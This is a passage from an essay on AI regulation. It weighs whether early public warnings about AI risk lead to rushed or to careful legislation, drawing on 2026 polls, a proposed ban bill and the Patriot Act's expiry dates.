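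Defenders of the warnings can reply that the public has not asked for the most drastic law. In June and September 2026, most people preferred standards to a ban, and more wanted to slow down than to stop. Defenders can also note that Germany's shutdown and the Patriot Act both followed disasters. Congress passed the Patriot Act within seven weeks of the attacks. A warning before a disaster gives legislators time to hold hearings, test alternatives and listen to opponents. If a serious AI disaster is likely at some point, people who want careful law have reason to start writing it before then.

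The reply makes a strong point about timing, but the danger remains. Legislators who act early also know less about the technology, and the poll on the Sanders and Casar bill suggests that a ban can win wide support within days of its announcement. Supporters could include an expiry date in the law so that Congress has to reconsider it once the alarm has passed. The Patriot Act had expiry dates for some of its most disputed powers, but Congress made most of those powers permanent in 2006.
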